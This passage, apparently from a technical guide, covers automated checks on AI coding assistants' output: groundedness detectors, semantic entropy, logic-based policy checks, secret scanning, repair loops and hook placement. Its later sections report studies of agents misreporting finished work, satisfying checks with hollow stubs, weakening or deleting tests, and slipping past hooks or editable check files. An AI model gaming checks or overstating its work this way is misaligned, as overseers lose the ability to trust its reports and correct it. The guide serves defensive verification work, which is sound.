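The second claim may be true, and adding the style guide to the sources could settle it.

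A model that rewrites claims while splitting text may accidentally correct them, so the check doesn't test what the assistant wrote. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) therefore instructs the splitting model to copy every claim exactly, even if it seems wrong. But a sentence such as "It also handles refunds" can't be checked alone unless the splitter works out what "it" refers to. Claimify, the method in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025), also identifies sentences that remain ambiguous even in context.

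The number of claims affects any overall score, as *DecMetrics* (2025) points out. Only the first of the three claims above is supported, so the score is 33%. If the splitter divides that claim into "the new code writes reminders" and "they are for invoices more than 30 days late", the score rises to 50%, although the summary is the same. Rejecting a text if any claim is contradicted avoids this problem.

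The search for a passage can also miss the right paragraph, in which case the check reports a supported claim as "not mentioned". Checking a claim that a contract sets no limit requires reading the whole contract.

### Entailment models

An entailment model estimates whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Developers train it on labelled pairs of texts. It can be small, which keeps the cost per claim low. Hobbs and Hinson (2026) write in *GauntletScore* that MiniCheck, a small model trained on synthetic examples, matched GPT-4 at this task.

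Checkers can overlook a missing condition. An answer that leaves out "if the item is unopened" still matches nearly every word of the policy. An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, tested several methods on answers to questions about policy documents, including some answers in which they had removed or reversed a condition. One method, MiniCheck, approved 35% of the answers it should have rejected.

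### Language-model judges

A judge is a general language model that receives the document and the claim and gives a verdict. It needs no training examples and can explain its decision, but every call costs money and takes time. In *DocScope* (2026), GPT-5.5 agreed with human labels on 90.7% of factual-consistency judgements, at about 3 cents per question. GPT-5.4 did equally well for half the price. Several companies have released decision models this year, which return a probability instead of text.

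Another option is to examine the judge's internal activity as it reads, rather than what it writes. *Grounding Probes* (2026) trained a simple classifier on that activity, and it did better than asking the same model directly. The classifier's F1 score was 0.76 overall, but only 0.40 on text from the two models that hallucinated least, which did so in roughly 10% of responses.

### Disagreement between repeated samples

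If a model is guessing, it will probably guess differently next time. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this into a measurement. They sample ten answers to the same question and put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, so that "10 MB" and "ten megabytes" count as one answer. Semantic entropy is the measure that secret scanners use, applied to groups of answers instead of characters:

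SE = −Σ *P*(*c*) ln *P*(*c*)

Here *P*(*c*) is the probability of group *c* or, in the simplest version, its share of the answers. Suppose seven of ten answers give the attachment limit as 10 MB, two as 25 MB and one as 5 MB. The entropy is then 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80. It would be zero if all ten agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed.

The method needs no source document, but it multiplies the computation needed to generate text. For longer texts, the software must also turn each claim into questions before sampling answers. Averaged over 30 combinations of older models and tasks, the method gave a wrong answer a higher uncertainty score than a right one 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure for ordinary entropy, which treats every wording as a different answer, was 69%.

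Semantic entropy can't detect an error that the model makes every time. If the training data contained only the provider's old limit, all ten answers will give that limit. Farquhar and colleagues exclude such errors from the scope of their method. The grouping can also be too strict. In one example, it separated "1998" from "1 October 1998" and flagged a correct answer.

### Translating policies into logic

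Some source documents consist of rules, and software can use proof to check statements against them. An and colleagues describe a check of this kind that Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells. A language model translates a policy document into logical rules, which people can correct. Other models then translate each answer into premises and a conclusion, and a solver (a program that tests logical formulas) compares these with the rules.

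Suppose a company may send a reminder only if an invoice is more than 30 days late and the customer hasn't disputed it. The assistant writes, "This invoice is 40 days late, so we can send a reminder."

| Part | In logic |
|---|---|
| Rule (*M*) | reminder allowed ⇔ (days late > 30 and not disputed) |
| Premise (*P*) | days late = 40 |
| Conclusion (*C*) | reminder allowed |

The answer is valid if *M* and *P* together imply *C*, and invalid if they imply that *C* is false. Here they imply neither, so the solver returns "satisfiable" with two scenarios, one with a dispute and one without. The assistant can use these scenarios to add the missing condition.

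AWS advertises "up to 99% verification accuracy" in *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025). The paper by An and colleagues, most of whom work for AWS, reports 99.4%, but for what they call soundness, the share of all decisions that were not wrongful approvals, so a check that approved nothing would score 100%. In 1,689 decisions, the system wrongly approved only 10 of 558 bad answers, but it also approved only 169 of 1,131 good ones. Its accuracy, meaning the share of decisions it got right, was 42.4%. When three language-model judges had to agree, they approved 30 bad answers and 366 good ones.

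Nobody had corrected the translated rules in that test. In a separate trial on an airline's refund policy, several hours of human correction raised the share of good answers approved from 25% to 45.5%, though the trial covered only 62 statements. Each check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average. According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, the service handles only English and ignores anything its rules have no variable for, so it might approve "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note."

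### How well current detectors do

The largest recent comparison uses LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark of 29,320 claims from 11 datasets, each paired with a document and a human judgment of whether the document supports it. Systems are scored on balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims they accept and the share of unsupported claims they catch. Hobbs and Hinson tested their company's product, GauntletScore, which breaks each claim into parts, has up to three models from different providers check them, and counts a contradiction only if two of the models agree. It scored 79.5%, level with the best single model on the public leaderboard in November 2026. The top systems all scored around 90% on one dataset and around 60% on another.

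Two of the three models, used alone, accepted about 89% of supported claims and flagged about 67% of unsupported ones. If 10% of claims were unsupported, only about 40% of the claims they flagged would be unsupported. The 10% figure is realistic, since Hobbs and Hinson cite hallucination rates of 6.5% to 19.2% for the newest models from four leading companies when summarising a supplied document.

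Long documents make the task harder. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, collected 3,224 answers that three models had written from source texts of up to 94,000 characters. These are the F1 scores of three kinds of detector:

| Detector | Under 1,000 characters | 1,000 to 5,000 | Over 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
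| Agreement between repeated samples, also with Claude | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| Small model trained on labelled examples | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

These detectors are old, but the problem persists. On full-length news articles with summaries of several sentences, the six single models with the highest averages on LLM-AggreFact scored only 64% to 68%. GauntletScore reached 76%, perhaps because it checks a summary part by part.

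Many tests are easier than they should be because they use short documents or artificial errors. *Fast and Faithful* (2026) introduced a test with documents averaging 17,500 tokens, but a model inserted the errors on request. Chen and colleagues found that deliberate errors are much easier to catch than those models make naturally. Their trained detector had an F1 score of 0.996 on a benchmark of deliberate errors and less than 0.68 on natural ones.

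### Human agreement as a ceiling

People also disagree about these verdicts, which limits how high a detector can meaningfully score. In the study by Chen and colleagues, individual annotators who had completed two rounds of training were right about 77% of the time. When two annotators agreed, they were right 89% of the time. The final labels combined up to six opinions.

Some of the detectors' apparent errors are errors in the labels. Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, re-examined 141 news summaries on which GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the original human label didn't all agree. Two of the researchers judged each case separately and agreed with each other on 88% of the cases from one dataset and 83% from the other. Both models had contradicted the original label in 84 cases, and the researchers' final decision matched the models in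 70 of them. However, the researchers had seen the models' reasons, which may have swayed them.

Detectors don't necessarily agree with human annotators as well as the annotators agree with each other. *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026) compared an automated judge of meeting summaries with two annotators. The judge agreed with the annotators about as well as they agreed with each other on whether a summary was complete, but less well on whether its facts were faithful to the meeting.

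### Whether a judge shares the writer's errors

The main objection to using one language model to judge another's output is that both have learned from similar text, so the judge may make the same factual errors as the writer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found this pattern when it used one model's answers as the key for grading other models. Wrong answers were marked correct if the judge had made the same mistake, which inflated the scores of all models weaker than the judge.

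Choosing a different kind of judge may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared decision models from two vendors with ordinary language models at grading against written criteria, and found that they tended to make mistakes in the same places. Checks that use strict logic can also fail when models misread a task in the same way. *FCP* (2026) describes a task about a gift card with a $500 cap that didn't specify whether a $5 bonus counted towards the cap. The two models that translated the task into logic and the three that wrote the code all assumed that it did, so the system certified three programs that violated the intended rule.

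These results don't transfer directly to groundedness. The judges in the 2025 study relied on their own answers, whereas a groundedness judge is given the document. A page that gives the limit as 5 MB contradicts "10 MB" regardless of what either model learned in training. Hobbs and Hinson found that when two models from different providers were both confident that a document supported a claim, they were right 98.7% of the time, but this covered only a fifth of the claims, presumably the easiest. They also cite a test on 495 claims in which a decision model and a leading language model were about equally accurate but made different errors.

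Combining models adds little, which suggests that their errors are not largely independent. On a sample of 2,992 claims, GauntletScore beat the strictest of its three models by 0.4 percentage points, which could be chance. Giving the models the source document reduces the problem of shared beliefs, but they can still misread the same sentence in the same way. A record that settles the question without a judge is more useful than a second judge, as StateMirror's lead over three language-model judges also suggests.

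### Checking an agent's report of its work

Such records exist for much of what a coding agent reports about itself. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined 435 reports from real sessions in public repositories and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. In a separate set of 339 claims that agents retracted after users challenged them, 69% overstated what the work had achieved.

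Most of these agents had done real work. One merged its changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done", but it had pushed to the wrong repository, so the pull request the user cared about hadn't changed. Another reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy", but the health check had covered the previous version. Outright cover-ups may be rarer. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) gave 14 agent set-ups small projects with a tempting shortcut, and most never reported the job as done after taking the shortcut.

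Ordinary software can test many such claims:

| Claim | Record | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| "All tests pass" | Command log | Did the full test suite run after the last edit, with at least one test and no failures? |
| "The fix is in the pull request" | Version control | Does the pull request's latest commit contain the fix? |
| "I updated seven files" | The code change | Does it touch those seven files? |
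| "The new version is live" | Deployment record | Is the running version the one with the fix? |

A test run supports a claim about the delivered file only if it took place after the last edit. In *AgentSWE* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its finished program produced the required output, but the delivered file differed from every version it had run. Comparing the hashes of the tested and delivered files would reveal the difference.

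The log must come from the software that ran the commands, because *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that an agent's report "is not an independent observation". *StateAct* (2026) hides the report from the checker. When the agent tries to finish, a second agent receives only the original task and access to the machine. It must find the deliverable itself and may not accept evidence from a side file the first agent created. *Veritas* (2026) applies a similar rule to customer service. If verifying a customer's identity should leave an entry in the database, a conversation that mentions a date of birth can't substitute for that entry.

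Claims that can't be checked against a simple record still need a judge, which can read the session log. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra each report, the session record and instructions based on the common types of false claim. On 2,356 claims, it caught 87% of the unfaithful ones, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. With only a one-line request to find unfaithful claims, it caught 60%, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The researchers caution that their labels may share errors with the detector. In one false alarm, the model flagged a claim that `npm install` had created a lockfile. The installation had succeeded, but no later command had listed the file.

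A log shows which checks ran, but somebody has to judge whether they cover the claim. One agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program and reported that it should start normally, but the user's next attempt to start it hung. Explanations are even harder to check. Another agent blamed a silent audio player on one browser function, although none of its tests had isolated that function as the cause. A reviewer could not have confirmed or refuted the diagnosis from the session's records without running a new experiment.

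## Running the checks together

The order of the checks matters because some depend on others. A reference lookup needs a syntax tree, so it has to run after the parser. A check on a library call needs the library, and a groundedness check needs the page that the output cites.

The scans for secrets and personal data come first because every later step can copy the text somewhere else. A link checker sends addresses to other companies' servers, and an outside judge receives the whole passage. Python's syntax errors quote the faulty line, so a missing quotation mark on the `API_KEY` line would put the key in the log. The scans can run before the syntax check because pattern rules work on plain text, including code that doesn't parse.

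The rest of the order depends on running time, since StateMirror's lookups took milliseconds and the language-model judges took many seconds. If the checks are independent and the program stops at the first failure, the fastest order on average sorts them by running time divided by the chance of rejecting an output, lowest first. For example, if a type checker takes 2.5 seconds and rejects 10% of outputs, and a judge takes 15 seconds and rejects 20%, the ratios are 25 and 75, so the type checker goes first even though the judge rejects more.

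But a program that stops at the first failure reports only one fault to the model per attempt. A good compromise is to run all the local checks, return their findings in one message, and start the network checks once the local ones pass.

### The invoice reply, check by check

Under that arrangement, the original invoice reply goes through two rounds of checks. The first five checks in this table run on the developer's machine, and the other four run after the model has repaired the faults found by the first five.

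| Check | Verdict | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Secrets | Fail: the quoted string in `API_KEY` | Replace it with a setting stored outside the program |
| Personal data | Fail: Jane's name and address. Pass: `billing@example.com`, the company's own address | Delete the comment about Jane |
| Syntax | Fail: the last comma in `settings.json`. Pass: `send_invoice.py` | Return to the model |
| Schema | Fail: `"three"` | Return to the model |
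| Repository | Exists: `billing/customers.py`. Absent: `get_invoice_email` | Return to the model with a list of the functions in that file |
| Registry | Absent: `example-invoice-mailer` | Block the installation and ask for a real package |
| Library call | Unknown: no package to look in | Check again once there is a package |
| Web address | Absent: the documentation link | Ask for a real page |
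| Groundedness | Unknown: no page to compare "up to 10 MB" with | Find a source or delete the statement |

The program shouldn't report the call to `send` as a separate fault, because the model may then try to repair the call instead of replacing the package. The schema check can run in the first round only if its parser accepts the stray comma. With a strict parser, the check wouldn't find `"three"` until the next attempt.

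Automatic repairs need checking too. If the scanner replaces the key with `os.environ["MAILER_KEY"]`, the file also needs `import os`, and the project has to declare the new setting. The file would parse without either, so the reference check has to run on the repaired file. The key is live, so somebody should also find out how the assistant got it.

The checks can detect seven of the faults here. If each check independently catches 90% of the faults it looks for, the chance of finding all seven is 0.9⁷, or 48%. More than half of such replies would still contain a fault after the model repaired every fault the checks found. An output that needed many repairs therefore deserves human review even if it passes.

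### How false alarms add up

Suppose six checks each wrongly flag 2% of sound outputs. If their errors are independent, the share of sound outputs with at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.98⁶ = 11.4%

Of the 960 sound outputs in the first section's example, about 110 would trigger a false alarm. To keep the combined rate at 2%, each check would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.34%. Real checks often raise false alarms on the same outputs, since a code fragment can trigger one in both the parser and the repository lookup. This overlap lowers the combined rate from about 110 in 960, but never below 2%.

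A parser or lookup returns the same result each time it gets the same text, so retrying clears a false alarm only if the model changes correct code. For example, if a check wrongly reports `import yaml` as invented, the model may replace a working library.

### Blocking, warning and checks that fail to run

A check should block when a miss would be hard to undo or when its alarms are nearly always right:

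| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| A key in a provider's format | Block |
| Code that doesn't parse, or data that doesn't fit its schema | Block |
| A function or file that is absent once the whole change is in place | Block |
| A package that the registry doesn't list | Block the installation |
| A deprecated function or a stale link | Warn |
| A varied string with no known format, a very new package, or a statement that a judge finds unsupported | Warn, and ask a person if the stakes are high |

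A team can measure a new check's precision before letting it block anything. agentgateway, a gateway between applications and models, has a "reject" setting that blocks flagged content and an "audit" setting that records the verdict and forwards the content unchanged. After a few weeks of audit records, the team can count how many alarms were correct.

A check that crashes can let everything through. Claude Code hooks are commands that run automatically at set points, such as before a file edit. According to Anthropic, a hook that exits with code 2 blocks the action. The action normally goes ahead if the hook exits with code 1, the usual sign of failure on Unix systems, or if it crashes or times out. A mistyped file path therefore disables the check, with only a notice in the transcript. Setting `onFailure` to `block` makes these failures block the action. Anthropic suggests testing this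 by leaving the script out and confirming that Claude Code blocks the next command.

Blocking on every failure would also let a registry outage stop all work. The sensible response to "unknown" depends on what happens next. A package installation should wait, but a comment with an unconfirmed link can go through with a warning. In either case, the program should repeat the lookup rather than ask the model to rewrite anything.

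### What to send back, and how often

A repair message should contain the original request, the faulty output and a list of the faults. Without the request, the model may simply remove whatever failed the check and leave part of the task undone. The message should identify a secret by its line number and omit its value.

*How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) used much the same method. Seven models wrote short Python functions. After each failed test, the model received the problem, its previous code and the error message, and it could attempt up to four repairs. Every model improved, by 5 to 17 percentage points on one benchmark and 16 to 30 on the other. The first two repairs accounted for 76% to 95% of the gain. The models repaired about 77% of undefined names but only about 45% of wrong results. The higher rate for undefined names is encouraging for existence checks, although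 the problems were easy and an undefined name in a short function is simpler to fix than a call to the wrong part of a large project.

Repairs after the first few bring little improvement. In *Is Three the Magic Number?*, Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues (2026) ran five tools that write code, write tests or translate code, using three low-cost models and allowing up to ten repairs. Most of the gain came in the first three or four repairs, and almost none came after the fifth to seventh. A plain chat loop that wrote tests took the longest to level off. Its completion rate rose by 12% at the third repair and 13% at the fourth, relative to the step before, then by 6% and 2% at the next two.

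The tool's design affected these curves more than the model did. One tool had two versions, only one of which included the tests in the first prompt. The first repair raised that version's completion rate by 5% and the other's almost tenfold, after which the two behaved alike. Including the schema or the list of real functions in the first prompt should likewise save an attempt.

Three attempts is therefore a reasonable limit. *SAFEdit* (2026) uses the same limit and supports it by citing *The Art of Repair*, which found that extra rounds sometimes made results worse. The program should rerun every check after each attempt, since a repair can introduce a new fault, and stop early if a fault it has already reported comes back. If faults remain when it stops, it should give them and the output to a person. The program should count the attempts rather than leave this to the model, which might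 ignore the limit as the small model ignored its link checker.

### Repairs that satisfy only the check

A model can pass a check without fixing the problem the check was meant to catch. In the billing application, it could add a `get_invoice_email` function that always returns an empty string. The lookup would pass because the function now exists, but no customer would get an invoice.

Agents do make repairs like this. *Executable but Unfaithful* (2026) examined 660 test suites that ran, written by the model DeepSeek alone or by three coding agents built on it. The tests used stand-ins for other parts of the program. When DeepSeek worked alone, most of its faults were stand-ins that behaved wrongly. The agents could run the tests and repair them, and two-thirds of their faults in Java and 82% in Python were in the assertions, the lines that state what should happen. Many of the assertions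 were missing. The paper attributes this to agents often removing a failure by weakening or deleting the strict test that caused it.

*Building to the Test* (2026) describes a more elaborate case, in which agents that could run the acceptance tests passed them with a throwaway demo, while the library they were supposed to build was unused or missing.

| Hollow repair | How to detect it |
|---|---|
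| An empty file at the missing path | Compare the file's contents with what the code expects to read |
| A function that does nothing | Search the syntax tree for new functions that are empty or return only a constant |
| A deleted link, with "up to 10 MB" still in place | Compare statements and citations before and after the repair |
| A deleted or weakened test | Compare the assertions before and after, and keep some tests where the agent can't edit them |

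A stub can be subtler than a single constant, so another method is to replace the new function with one that does nothing and rerun the tests. If they still pass, they are no evidence that the function works. *SWE Atlas* (2026) used this method on agent-written tests. In one task, the benchmark replaced the whole body of an e-mail-processing function with `return 0`. GPT-5.4 had tested the function only on messages that the program had already seen, where the right answer is 0, so its test also passed on the broken version.

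The agent's own tests are a poor safeguard here. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents extend a project in stages, 73.8% of stages ended with the agent's last test passing. Only 52.7% of those stages passed the hidden tests, compared with 50.4% of all stages.

Deletion is sometimes the right repair. It works for the comment about Jane, and for an invented link if the statement it supported is deleted too.

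### Streaming

A model that streams its reply sends it in pieces as it writes, so a key can be split between two pieces. If a piece ends after the first 25 characters of a 40-character GitHub token, the pattern rule finds no complete token and releases those 25 to the user.

One remedy is to overlap the pieces so that the checker can recognise a split key when the rest of it arrives. By default, NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails checks 200 tokens at a time and includes the last 50 from the previous piece, according to NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration*. But by the time the checker recognises the key, the user already has the first part. The default settings also send each piece to the user before checking it. Turning off `stream_first` makes the text wait for the check, but the first part of a split key can still get out because it looks harmless on its own.

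To prevent that, the checker must hold back the last *L* − 1 characters until more text arrives, where *L* is the length of the longest secret it looks for. For a 40-character GitHub token, that is 39 characters. A private key can be about 1,700 characters long, but it starts with a recognisable line, so the checker can hold everything from that line to the closing one. Holding back the last *L* − 1 characters also protects e-mail addresses.

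Amazon's guardrail service has a mode that scans each piece of a streamed response before sending it and a faster one that scans in the background. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* says the faster mode can't mask sensitive information. A coding agent usually writes a file in one tool call, so the check can wait for the complete text.

### Output size and cost

AWS's *Best practices for applying Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to code generation workflows* puts a typical chat reply at 100 to 500 characters and code output at 5,000 to more than 50,000. Bedrock Guardrails scans every 50 characters by default, so a 5,000-character function triggers 100 scans, or five if the interval is raised to 1,000 characters.

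The service measures use in text units of up to 1,000 characters for each type of safeguard, and shorter text counts as a whole unit. With three safeguards, a 5,000-character function uses 300 units at the default interval and 15 at the longer one. AWS also describes a team of 15 developers whose assistants generate 1,500 scans a second, which would require each assistant to write a function of that length every second. If each assistant wrote one every 25 seconds, the team would generate 60 scans a second.

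AWS recommends scanning text when it passes from one level of trust to another: when a user's request arrives, when the code is complete, and when an agent writes a file or runs a command. It advises skipping the model's intermediate reasoning. This avoids a lot of scanning, but it is safe only if nobody stores the reasoning, because a key exposed in a log is also a leak.

The sample code needs changes before anyone relies on it. It cuts text into blocks of 1,000 characters with no overlap, so about 4% of 40-character keys would be split between two blocks. It also judges risk by words in the file and postpones the scan of "low-risk" code until commit. `send_invoice.py` would count as low-risk because its link contains "docs" and none of the high-risk words matches `API_KEY`.

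AWS also suggests skipping files that haven't changed since the last scan. This works for secrets as long as the rules stay the same, but not for references, because a function can disappear from the repository while the file that calls it doesn't change.

### In the agent's loop, at commit and in continuous integration

Continuous integration is a service that builds and tests a project on a separate machine whenever somebody uploads a change.

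| Where the check runs | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's loop | The agent can repair the fault while it still has the context | The change may be incomplete, and some writes may bypass the check |
| Commit hook | It sees the whole change before Git records it | Whoever makes the commit can skip it |
| Continuous integration | The team can require it before merging, and it starts from a clean copy | Feedback is slower, and any secret has already left the machine |

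Secret and syntax checks should run inside the generation loop, and a package check should run before the install command. References are easier to check at commit, when every file in the change exists. Push protection then checks for secrets between commit and upload. Continuous integration can repeat all of these checks and add the slower ones on links and prose.

*GenAI-based development platform* (Richardson, 2026) describes a working set-up with four layers. The first is a written checklist of tools, including a linter and a type checker, for Claude Code to run before each commit. A commit hook repeats most of the list and adds the tests and Gitleaks. GitHub then runs the tests and further checks on every push, and a final review of code quality can block a pull request from merging. Richardson added the hook partly because Claude Code often called a problem "pre-existing" or otherwise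 acceptable and did not fix it. The hook now catches nearly all the quality problems, so code rarely fails the final review.

The checklist is an instruction, so it only changes how likely the model is to run the tools. In *AgentLens* (2026), 11 of 32 reviews of coding agents' work found lapses such as skipping a required step or acting before approval. In 13 of the 32, the agent overstated its checks, for example by reporting success after a check had failed. A hook runs regardless of what the model writes, and its result doesn't depend on the model's report.

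Hooks in the agent's loop still have gaps. Anthropic notes that a hook on the editing tools misses files that Claude Code creates through shell commands, and that a hook that runs after a tool can't undo the tool's action. Another hook can scan all changed files when the agent tries to finish, and send it back to work if it finds a fault. But Claude Code overrides that hook after it blocks the agent eight times in a row without progress, so the agent can finish with the fault still in place. A later check then has to stop the merge.

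Checking only the model's replies also misses the data that agents exchange with tools. AWS's *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK* adds three checkpoints for this data.

Who controls a check's settings matters as much as where the check runs. Anyone who can edit a project's settings file can turn off the hooks defined there, but only an administrator can turn off centrally managed Claude Code hooks. AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* describes rules that run at a gateway outside the agent's code, where the agent can't see them. In continuous integration, the equivalent is to stop the agent from editing the files that define the checks, because an agent that can rewrite the test script can make any change pass.
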